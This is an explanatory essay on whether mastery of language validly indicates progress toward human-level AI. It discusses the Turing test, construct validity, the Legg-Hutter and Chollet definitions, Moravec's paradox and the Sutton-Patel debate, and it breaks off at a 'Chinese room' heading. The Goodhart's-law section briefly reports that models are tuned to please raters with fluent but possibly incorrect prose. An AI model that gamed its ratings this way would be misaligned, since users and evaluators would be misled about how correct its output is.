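# Is Mastery of Language a Valid Indicator of Progress Toward Human-Level AI?

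## What the question asks and what makes an indicator valid

Researchers cannot directly measure progress toward human-level artificial intelligence (AI), so they rely on indicators, which are things they can measure and take as signs of that progress. The question here is whether mastery of language, one of the oldest indicators, is a valid one. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation, in what is now called the Turing test. Today's leading AI systems grew out of large language models, which are neural networks that first learn to predict text. By Turing's standard, a machine that writes like an educated adult looks close to human-level AI.

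People disagree about whether mastery of language is a valid indicator of progress toward human-level AI, partly because they disagree about what intelligence is. One school defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a complex environment, where an environment is anything a system observes and acts on, such as a game, a computer or the physical world. Finding a way out of a forest takes intelligence but no words, so this school considers fluent speech weak evidence. The other school replies that people talk about everything, and that a machine could not converse well on every subject without most of the abilities people talk about.

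Informed people still disagree widely about whether AI has reached human-level intelligence, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it has. As Johnson summarises their argument for the University of California, machines should be held to the standard that people apply to one another, and since no individual knows everything or can do every task, a machine need not either. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say current language models have reached the first two, so even they do not rest their case on conversation alone. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models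 Can Do Without Thought*, objected that the claim depends on functionalism, roughly the theory that a mind is a matter of what a system does and not of what it is made of. Test scores cannot settle that objection, but they can help show which abilities a system has and whether its language is a guide to the others.

### Human-level AI and the two halves of language mastery

Human-level AI is a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and they differ over which people and which tasks should count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides cognition into ten domains, adapts psychological tests designed for people, and gives each domain a tenth of the total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026),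 from Google DeepMind, also lists ten faculties, but it proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting a profile of strengths and weaknesses. The first paper excludes physical skill, while the second counts motor movements among the outputs a system may produce. These choices affect how good an indicator language appears to be, because it will look better the more of the listed tasks a system can complete in words.

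Language mastery means using language as well as a competent adult does. It includes both formal and functional competence, a distinction Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) draw in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and patterns. A writer shows it by choosing "are" over "is" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", because the verb has to agree with "dogs" even though "bedroom" is nearer. Functional competence is the ability to get things done with language. Someone who asks a colleague for a lift home needs a grammatical sentence, but also needs to know that the colleague has a car, is going the right way, and is on good enough terms with them for the favour. Mahowald and colleagues count knowledge of what words and their combinations mean as formal, and general knowledge of the things words refer to as functional.

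Using language as an indicator involves a trade-off between formal and functional competence. Formal competence is fairly easy to test, but it may not be closely tied to other abilities. Functional competence by definition draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world and understanding of other people, so it is closely tied to other abilities but hard to test. A full test would have to cover most of what "human-level" means, so the indicator would save little work. Arguments on this subject often go wrong by using evidence of formal competence to draw conclusions about functional competence.

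### How a language model comes to use language

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in text from an enormous collection, most of it from the web. A training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces whole answers or actions, and a reward, which may come from human ratings or an automatic check, makes the successful ones more likely to recur. Developers can then run the model as an agent, a system that chooses actions in an environment over many steps. To do this, they wrap it in a harness, software that gives the model tools and memory, carries out the actions it writes down, and feeds the results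 back as new input.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the software around the model (the harness), because that is what people will use. They admit that this has the awkward result of making the intelligence a tester credits to a model depend on its harness. This is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting language, but it may teach more than formal competence. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that internet text records the products of human thinking, such as political arguments, mathematical reasoning and recalled history, so a model that predicts the text better also models those products better. It is an open question how much of the thinking the model also learns. Later stages of training reward results, so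 a developer can improve what an agent gets done without improving its prose.

### Four claims that share one sentence

The sentence "language is a valid indicator" can express at least four claims, and different evidence would refute each.

The necessity claim is that no system can be human-level without mastering language. A single human-level system that could not use language like an adult would refute it. Until such a system exists, the nearest evidence comes from people and animals that reason or plan with little or no language. The claim needs careful wording because some definitions make it true automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues give reading and writing a tenth of their score, so a system that cannot read can never reach 100%. The question is therefore whether a system could match people at everything else without language. Turing did not commit himself to necessity. The Stanford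 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes an intelligent machine that would fail his test at once because it refuses, on moral grounds, to pretend to be human.

The sufficiency claim is that any system that has mastered language is human-level. One fluent system with clear gaps in other abilities would refute it. Mahowald and colleagues call the everyday version of this claim, that whoever is good at language must be good at thought, a fallacy. They also describe a second fallacy, that whatever is bad at thought must be a bad model of language. The two are logically equivalent, so one counterexample refutes both.

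Ned Block proposed a counterexample in principle, a creature since nicknamed Blockhead that converses perfectly without thinking by looking up every reply in a stored table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an estimate that a table for only 50 exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. Blockhead therefore challenges the claim that perfect conversation logically guarantees thought, but not the use of that claim as a rule of thumb for machines that someone could build. The encyclopedia also points out that ruling out giant tables does not rule out other ways of imitating intelligence.

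Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, full marks for reading and writing, zero for storing new long-term memories, and 57% overall. If mastery of language means what their reading and writing tests cover, GPT-5 is a counterexample to the claim that mastery is sufficient for human-level AI. It is a weaker counterexample if mastery means the full use that adults make of language. Adults build on what they said to each other last week, and a system that stores nothing new cannot do that, so a defender of the claim can reply that GPT-5 had not mastered language in use.

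The more modest correlation claim is that, across systems, better language tends to go with more general ability. A single exception cannot refute a tendency, so a critic needs a broad sample in which the two are unrelated, or in which the relation disappears after controlling for a common cause. Model size is an obvious candidate, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns found that when researchers apply the statistical methods of intelligence testing to language models, the "abilities" they extract are often proxies for model size. A correlation caused by size is still useful for prediction while developers keep building systems the same way, but it may fail without warning once they find a method that improves language without improving general ability, or the reverse.

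The tracking claim is that language improves in step with general ability at every stage, so measuring one tells us the level of the other. This is the closest of the four claims to what "progress" suggests, and the easiest to refute, since any long period in which one changes and the other doesn't is a counterexample. Saturation produces such periods, because a test can't distinguish between systems that all score near the maximum. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the reading and writing score of Hendrycks and colleagues rose from 6 to 10 out of 10 while the total rose from 27% to 57%. This looks like tracking, though two models are limited evidence. The remaining 43 points are all in other domains, so even if the reading and writing score was informative up to this point, it can't register any further progress.

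### Construct validity

Psychologists call a quality that they cannot observe directly, such as personality, a construct. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the construct it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several ways of checking construct validity, all of which apply to language.

A test has face validity if it appears to measure what it is meant to measure. This is the least demanding check, and conversation has strong face validity because people are used to judging one another's minds by what they say. Content validity requires the test to cover every important part of the construct, and a test that consists of written exchanges may miss abilities such as finding one's way through a building. Language tests have predictive validity if the systems with the best language go on to do best at other work. A test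 has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same quality, and discriminant validity if its scores do not merely follow something else, such as the amount of text a model has memorised.

For a language test to indicate progress toward human-level AI, it has to measure mastery of language, and mastery of language has to indicate general ability. Tests have a poor record on the first condition. In a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, *The field of natural language processing is chasing the wrong goal*, Jesse Dunietz argued that many of the gains made by systems of that time on reading-comprehension tests came from accidental patterns in the questions, not from comprehension. Test designers have not been strict since then either. When Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences up to 2024, 78.2% of the articles defined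 what they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The reviewers agreed with each other only moderately, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

An indicator can also lose its validity. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, states that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) gives the example of coaching people for parts of an IQ test, which raises their marks but makes those marks less useful for predicting how they will do at other tasks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists ways this happens to AI benchmarks: test items leak into the training data, companies report selectively, and developers tune their models to please the people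 who rate them. Such tuning matters especially for language, because fluent prose is pleasant to read whether or not it is correct.

### What a pass is worth

A calculation shows how much damage this can do. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that, before any test, the chance that a given system is human-level is 10%. Suppose also that 95% of human-level systems and 5% of lesser systems pass a certain language test. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system which passes is human-level:

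(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 68%

Now let developers train for the test, so that 60% of the lesser systems pass as well. The term 0.05 becomes 0.60, and the result drops to 0.095 / 0.635, or about 15%. The same arithmetic for 1,000 invented systems, of which 100 are human-level, looks like this:

| | Before training for the test | After training for the test |
|---|---|---|
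| Human-level systems that pass | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Lesser systems that pass | 45 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| Chance of human level after a pass | about 68% | about 15% |
| Chance of human level after a fail | about 0.6% | about 1.4% |

As the last row shows, a fail remains almost as informative when systems are trained for the test, even though such training ruins the value of a pass, because nearly all human-level systems still pass. Language could therefore remain a good way to rule systems out long after a pass has stopped being good evidence that a system is human-level.

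The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Turing's proposal as probabilistic, meaning that success should raise confidence, and should raise it more if the questioning is long, the questioners are skilled and there are many sessions. Repeating the test helps when lesser systems pass by luck. If each has a 5% chance of passing on any one occasion, a second independent pass raises confidence from 68% to about 98%. But repetition doesn't help if training enables the same 60% of lesser systems to pass every time.

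The example also holds the starting chance fixed at 10%. A defender of language could fairly reply that training for a language test might build some of the other abilities too. If it had raised the share of human-level systems to 40%, a system that passed would have about a 51% chance of being human-level, even with 60% of the lesser systems passing. This possibility is central for large language models because pretraining is practice at language from the start. Which of the invented figures is nearer the truth depends on whether that practice mainly produces better sentences or also builds the abilities that people use to write them.

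## Theory: intelligence as optimisation in a complex environment

Many AI researchers judge a machine by what it can get done, and the quality of its sentences matters to them only as far as it helps. John McCarthy, who named the field, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" presumably excludes strength and money, which also help people achieve their goals. After surveying definitions from psychologists and computer scientists, Legg and Hutter (2007) similarly defined intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Even the psychologist Steven Pinker, best known for his work on language, defines intelligence by the pursuit of goals.

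None of these definitions mentions language. Language could still indicate intelligence, as smoke indicates fire without being part of its definition. But anyone who uses language this way has to show that systems which talk well also tend to achieve goals well.

### Counting optimisation in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to measure how well an agent achieves its goals. Optimisation here means steering events toward outcomes that rank high by some goal. Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, then calculates the fraction that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The smaller this fraction, the less likely it is that chance would have done as well. Optimisation power, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal. An agent that achieves the best of 1,024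 equally likely outcomes has exerted 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Achieving the best of a million takes about 20 bits.

Fluent text scores very high on this measure. There are 27^100, or about 2^475, possible strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Legg and Hutter report that people can predict English well enough to compress it to about one bit per character, which suggests that roughly 2^100 of those strings are plausible English. Random typing would therefore produce plausible English about once in 2^375 attempts, so a system that aims at plausible English and produces one such string has exerted about 375 bits of optimisation. However, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits in a single domain. The 375 bits are all in the domain of strings of letters, so we can't infer from them whether the same system could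 repair a pump.

The measure also ranks some tasks oddly. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared two goals for writing out 10 million binary digits. The first is to make all the digits the same. Only two strings do that (all ones and all zeros), so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. The second is to make the digits play as a pleasant song. Far more strings do that, so success counts for fewer bits, although nearly everyone would call composing the song harder. Yudkowsky replied that making the digits identical looks easy to us only because we immediately see a short program that does it, and that a blind searcher would find it harder than the song. That is a fair defence of the number of bits as a description of outcomes, but it doesn't measure how much ability a task demands, which is what an indicator needs to measure.

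Another commenter imagined a fool who learns the password to an enormous bank account. He can now do things that Einstein couldn't, without being any cleverer. Testers of AI agents face the same difficulty, because a system with better tools or wider access can achieve more than another without being more intelligent.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to people, dogs, flies and programs alike. Their agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a reward, a number that reflects how well the agent is doing. They considered telling the agent its goal in words, as one would tell a person, but decided that this assumed too much, since verbal explanations don't work well on cats or dogs. They used reward instead, much as an animal trainer uses food. Their measure therefore doesn't require language, and a system that has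 never seen a word can score well on it.

They give the example of a game in which two coins are tossed and the player guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. The formula adds up an agent's results over all such games:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's universal intelligence.
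- π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule that gives the next observation and reward.
- Σ_μ means that we add up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
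- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights differ between environments because there are infinitely many of them, and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that also prefer the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying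 intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

Legg and Hutter discuss Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It would score very low on their measure because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, since it could learn a little in almost any environment. By the same reasoning, a system that could only converse would also score very low, however well it conversed.

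### A toy case, and what it depends on

Suppose there are only three environments: a maze with a complexity of 2 bits and a weight of 1/4, a board game with 4 bits and a weight of 1/16, and a conversation with 6 bits and a weight of 1/64. An agent that gets full reward in conversation and none elsewhere scores 1/64, or 0.016. An agent that masters the maze and the board game but can't converse scores 1/4 + 1/16, or 0.313, which is twenty times as much. If the complexities of the maze and the conversation were swapped, the first agent would score 0.25 and the second 0.078. A third agent that gets half the available reward in every environment would score 0.164 in both cases.

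| Agent | Maze 2 bits, board game 4, conversation 6 | Conversation 2 bits, board game 4, maze 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Only converses | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| Masters the maze and the board game | 0.313 | 0.078 |
| Gets half the reward in all three | 0.164 | 0.164 |

The two specialists have swapped places, though their abilities are the same. The only change is in the length of the program needed to describe each environment, which depends on the reference machine. Similarly, a task that takes one line in one programming language can take fifty in another. On a machine with a built-in command for holding a conversation, conversation would count as simple.

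Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem. Changing the reference machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number appears in an exponent, so even the four-bit shift in the toy case multiplies a weight by 16. They expect the choice of machine to matter little for highly capable agents that do well almost everywhere, as long as the machine is simple. The last row of the table shows why this is plausible, since an agent that does equally well in every environment keeps the same score when the weights are reshuffled. Reshuffling can greatly change the score of an agent that is strong in one area and weak in others.

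Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which one first move brings full reward forever and another brings none. If the weights are chosen so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine under which its score is as close as you like to the best available. That machine gives most of the weight to an environment that cuts off all reward as soon as an agent acts differently from that agent. Conversely, the agent that is best under one reference machine can score close to the minimum under another.

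Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, so the result does not mean that any sensible choice of machine would rank a do-nothing agent highest. But nobody has managed to define a natural machine. Leike and Hutter report that one attempt, which ranked machines by how easily they can simulate one another, failed. Until someone succeeds, whoever picks the machine decides how much conversation counts relative to mazes, because the formula does not determine it.

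Prediction avoids this problem. Leike and Hutter point out that if the task is only to predict the next symbol in a sequence that a program could generate, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. This is because a predictor sees the right answer after every guess. An agent that wrongly expects disaster from some action will never try it, and so will never find out that it was wrong. Skill at prediction therefore has a firmer mathematical footing than skill at achieving goals. This somewhat weakens the view that predicting text is a poor substitute for achieving goals, although prediction may still be the wrong thing to measure.

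The formula has a further problem as a measure of human-level AI, which is hard to see from the small numbers in the toy case. A program that describes a real conversation has to describe the other speaker, and that would take an enormous number of bits. If it took a million, the conversation's weight would be 2^(−1,000,000), and a real kitchen's would be hardly any larger. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to environments much simpler than any that people live in. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether humans would score well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. If competent adults might score badly on a scale, we can't use that scale alone to judge when a machine has reached their level.

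No one can calculate the universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn the definition into a practical test, which they describe as not straightforward. The original proposal was to try an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and weight the results. The formula is more useful as a precise statement of the idea that doing one thing superbly is worth less than doing many things fairly well. Mastery of language meets that standard if it means using sentences to manage in the thousands of situations where people use them, but not if it means only the single ability to produce good sentences.

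### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill, even across many tasks. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, an engineer can give a machine almost any level of skill without making it better at handling something new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account the and breadth of the tasks, how unfamiliar they are to the system, the knowledge it started with and the experience it has had.

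Chollet uses chess to explain why people misjudge machines, and his explanation applies almost word for word to language. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that could also be used to learn many other things. We are therefore right to infer intelligence from a person's good chess. The inference fails for a chess program, which needn't have acquired its skill that way. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks. On this account, we can infer intelligence from how well a person talks, but not from how well a model trained on a large part of the internet does. He also calls the Turing test a red herring, because it leaves the definition of intelligence to judges who don't have one.

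Legg and Hutter disagree with him about how efficiency relates to intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They do give credit for learning quickly during the test, since an agent that learns slowly misses out on reward. But they don't count what the agent went through before the test against it.

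This difference affects how much credit a language model should get for its fluency. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the text a model read in pretraining is just part of how it came to be what it is. Under Chollet's, that text counts as experience, and a model that needed far more of it than a child needs should get correspondingly less credit. Which definition is right depends on the question. How a system learned doesn't matter for judging whether it can do a person's job today, but it does matter for judging how close the field is to machines that can pick up any job, because the next job may not come with many examples to learn from.

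Chollet's definition is hard to turn into a test without narrowing it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the puzzles built on his idea may measure skill at that class of puzzle. The most recent set, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reduces efficiency to the number of actions an agent needs to solve a game it has never seen.

### The argument from evolution

Some of the opposition to language as an indicator comes from robotics. In *Intelligence without Representation*, Rodney Brooks (1991) noted that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, so everything unique to humans evolved in less than a thousandth of that time. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple to add once a creature can move around a changing world, sense what is in it and stay alive. He worked on robots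 that could do a little of this, and thought it was a mistake to start with language or expert knowledge.

In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec (1988) had already observed that computers easily do what people find hard, such as playing draughts, but can hardly do what a one-year-old does without effort, such as recognising things and moving among them. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He also gave an evolutionary explanation, which is that perception and movement feel easy because natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine them, while abstract thought is recent and we are still rather bad at it.

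If this is right, people are poor judges of what an achievement shows about intelligence. We are impressed when someone writes an essay but not when they clear a table, although clearing a table may rely more on the abilities that took evolution longest to develop. It also means that a machine could acquire the recent abilities without the ancient ones, so we could not infer its other abilities from its language.

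The timetable is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Evolution was not directed at producing language, so the time language took to appear doesn't measure how hard it was to produce. It may have come late because few animals would have gained much from it, or because it depends on nearly everything that evolved before it. In the second case, an animal's ability to talk would show that it has all those other abilities too. We couldn't infer the same about a machine trained on text, because it did not have to develop through the same stages.

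Language turned out to be harder for machines than draughts. Programs that could talk fluently about almost anything arrived about a quarter of a century after Deep Blue, and they needed an immense amount of human writing. On Moravec's scale, language seems to sit between chess and walking, which makes it better evidence of progress toward human-level AI than chess was, though perhaps not of progress in the abilities that he and Brooks had in mind.

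In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, take Moravec's paradox further by arguing that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution fitted us for survival in the physical world, and we don't notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player of his time, is good at chess only by comparison with other humans. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace general intelligence as the goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, the ability to learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and also to do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

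They use the coffee test, in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen, to argue that language alone is not enough for intelligence, and they say Chen and colleagues claimed otherwise. That is a little unfair, since Chen and colleagues also appealed to olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems. The coffee test also illustrates the argument without proving it. A machine with no arms would fail the test even if it could explain how to make coffee in any kitchen, and that failure would count against its intelligence only if the definition of intelligence included physical skill.

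Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise the other definitions in this section. They argue that no finite system could do well in every computable environment, as Legg and Hutter's ideal requires. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which they take to mean that no single method works best on every problem. But that theorem gives all problems equal weight, while Legg and Hutter deliberately give simple ones more. The practical point about limited resources still holds. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough, and so handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

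If human intelligence is a bundle of specialised abilities, then language is one of them. In people, language indicates the other abilities because people have all of them, but we would have to check whether it does so in machines. One could also test speed of adaptation through language. A tester could explain the rules of a newly invented game, or teach the system a made-up language, and see how many examples it needed. That would be much closer to what Chollet and Goldfeder et al. want to measure than judging the system's prose would be.

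### Learning from text and learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who received the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models are the wrong place to start. He explained why in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which is useful because Patel argued back. Sutton says that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he calls language "just a small veneer on the surface". Moravec had earlier described deliberate reasoning as a veneer too.

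Sutton's main complaint is that text predictors have no goal. He endorses McCarthy's definition, and says that a system without goals is merely behaving. Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton answered that it doesn't count because it doesn't change the world, because the tokens arrive whether or not the model predicts them. He also argued that these models predict what a person would say, whereas a model of the world would predict what will happen. He added that if a user replies in a way the model did not predict, the model isn't surprised and doesn't learn from it.

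Part of this disagreement comes from confusing pretraining with deployment. In pretraining, a model learns from its wrong predictions. Once it is deployed, its tokens are actions rather than predictions of someone else's text, and their consequences usually don't change its parameters. Patel pointed out that a model working on a maths problem may abandon a failing approach and try another, so it can adapt within a single session, but Sutton wants lasting changes. Hendrycks and colleagues support him on this point, since they gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new long-term memories, a defect that good prose doesn't reveal.

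Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose agents that learn over long stretches of their own activity, act on the world through more than conversation, and are rewarded for measured results rather than people's opinions of their answers. They argue that a system which only imitates people will inherit the limits of what people believe. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago would have explained the physical world by spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. This implies that language mastery can at best show that a machine has caught up with what people have already written down. That would matter to anyone hoping for new science, but it matters less for judging whether a machine is human-level, since most adults don't make discoveries either.

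Patel's best reply was that humans are unusual in how much they learn by imitation. He cited Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge, and gave the example of seal hunting in the Arctic. No one could work out from scratch how to find a seal, kill it and make it safe to eat, so each generation has to copy its elders, perhaps with small improvements. Patel added that to understand the abilities that took people to the moon, we should look at what squirrels lack. Sutton accepted the account of seal hunting but said that imitation is a small addition to learning by trial and error, and that we were animals before we had language.

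Their underlying disagreement is about which part is hard to build. If trial-and-error learning is nearly all of intelligence, a machine that has mastered only language has little of it. If engineers can supply that part by other means, the ability to absorb what a culture knows may be the bigger step. The seal hunt doesn't settle this, and it isn't really an example of learning through language, because an apprentice can learn a good deal by watching. Language lets people learn from those they will never meet. A language model has this advantage in an extreme form, since it has absorbed more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime.

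A defender of language can also accept the optimisation definition and use it to support their view. Adults have to achieve their goals in environments that are largely social and verbal. They use language to negotiate rents, persuade employers, comfort friends and explain symptoms to doctors. An agent that couldn't do these things would fail in much of human life, however well it solved mazes. This is a good case that language is necessary for a system meant to live and work among people. It is only a partial case that language is sufficient, because being able to negotiate a tenancy agreement doesn't help much with repairing a burst pipe. The argument also supports only functional competence, since a system could write flawless sentences and still fail at negotiation.

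Patel also replied that developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, and that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Surely, he argued, those models had the goal of getting the answer right. Sutton agreed that mathematics has a goal, finding the proof, but called mathematics a special case because its consequences can be computed, whereas a system has to learn from experience what happens in the physical world.

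Silver and Sutton's leading example complicates Sutton's position. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, began with a pretrained language model and about 100,000 proofs by people, then generated some 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Imitation gave it a foundation for learning from experience, as Patel said it could. Sutton replied that people who start from human knowledge have tended to get stuck in it and lose to those who didn't. That is a prediction about which research programme will win, and it could be right even if today's models are very capable.

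These replies support language models more than they support language as an indicator of progress. Suppose two models were trained on the same text and write equally well, but one has since had a year of reinforcement learning on programming and laboratory work. That model may be able to do far more than the other, but we couldn't tell which was which from a conversation about the weather. The more of a system's ability comes from rewarded practice, the less we can learn about that ability from its prose, unless the conversation turns to things it could have learned only through that practice.

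### Could reward produce language?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is Enough* that a capable agent trying to maximise a single reward in a rich enough environment would develop perception, social skill, language and other abilities, because each would help it get more reward. An agent among people might learn that asking for something works better than grabbing it, or that heeding a warning keeps it from harm. The paper contrasts this with learning to model a body of text. Language in use is tied to seeing and acting, it has consequences, and new situations call for saying things that no one has written.

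"Reward Is Enough" demonstrates no agent that learned to talk this way, and it offers no guarantee that one could do so in a reasonable amount of time. Human children are not a clean example either, because they grow up around adults who already speak and have brains with a long evolutionary history. But the hypothesis shows that the strength of language as evidence of general ability depends heavily on how a system learned it. If an agent started with nothing but rewards and learned to talk because talking helped it obtain them, its speech would be strong evidence, since it would have had to understand its surroundings and the people in them. The same sentences from a system trained to predict sentences are weaker evidence, because that training is a more direct way to produce them. How much weaker depends on how much of the world a system has to understand in order to predict what people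 write about it.

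## Theory: why language might stand in for general intelligence

The idea that conversation reveals a general mind is much older than computers. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes considered how we could tell a person from a machine that looked exactly like one. He could imagine a machine that asked what you wanted when touched in one place and cried out in pain when touched in another, but not one that varied its words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Descartes thought of reason as a universal instrument that works in every situation, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does. Since people may bring up anything in conversation, a machine would soon lack the arrangement it needed to reply.

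Descartes's second test concerned actions. He argued that a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show it had never acted from understanding. He therefore looked for generality in actions as well as in speech, which puts him fairly close to those who define intelligence by the achievement of goals.

### What questions and answers can reach

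In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing gave conversation the same role but thought machines might succeed at it. He wrote that questions and answers seem "suitable for introducing almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his sample dialogue covers poetry, arithmetic and chess. The witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. It takes 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is too small by 100, presumably because a person might make that mistake. It then takes 15 seconds to find checkmate in a chess position.

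Written questions can cover nearly every subject, but they test only the abilities that people can exercise in writing. The argument is strongest for the chess problem, because writing down a move amounts to playing it, so a machine that can always name a good move can play chess. Much other work also produces text, such as a legal opinion, a computer program or a translation. But if the interrogator asks how to get a sofa round a bend in the stairs, the answer only describes the work, and someone who has never lifted a sofa might describe it well. Turing accepted this limit. His interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations, so the witnesses can boast as much as they like about their strength or heroism. He saw no reason to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

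A real test also covers only the subjects the judge asks about. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play his game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Suppose a system is hopeless at 5% of subjects and a judge has time for ten questions on randomly chosen subjects. The chance that all ten miss its weak subjects is 0.95^10, about 60%. With fifty questions, it is about 8%. A judge who knows where machines tend to fail would need fewer questions to find a weak subject.

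The result therefore depends heavily on the judge. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Rapaport thinks that language models satisfy most of the people who chat with them, and some experimenters report that models have passed formal versions of the test. Experts who probe for missing features of intelligence mostly remain unconvinced.

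Simple programs have long been able to impress friendly judges. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words and ranking them. If someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, it picks "father" over "everybody" and asks what else comes to mind about him. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, reports that the program needs only about 200 lines of code, and that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block adds that the program rarely fools people for long if they set out to explore what it can do.

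### Stored answers and the Chinese room

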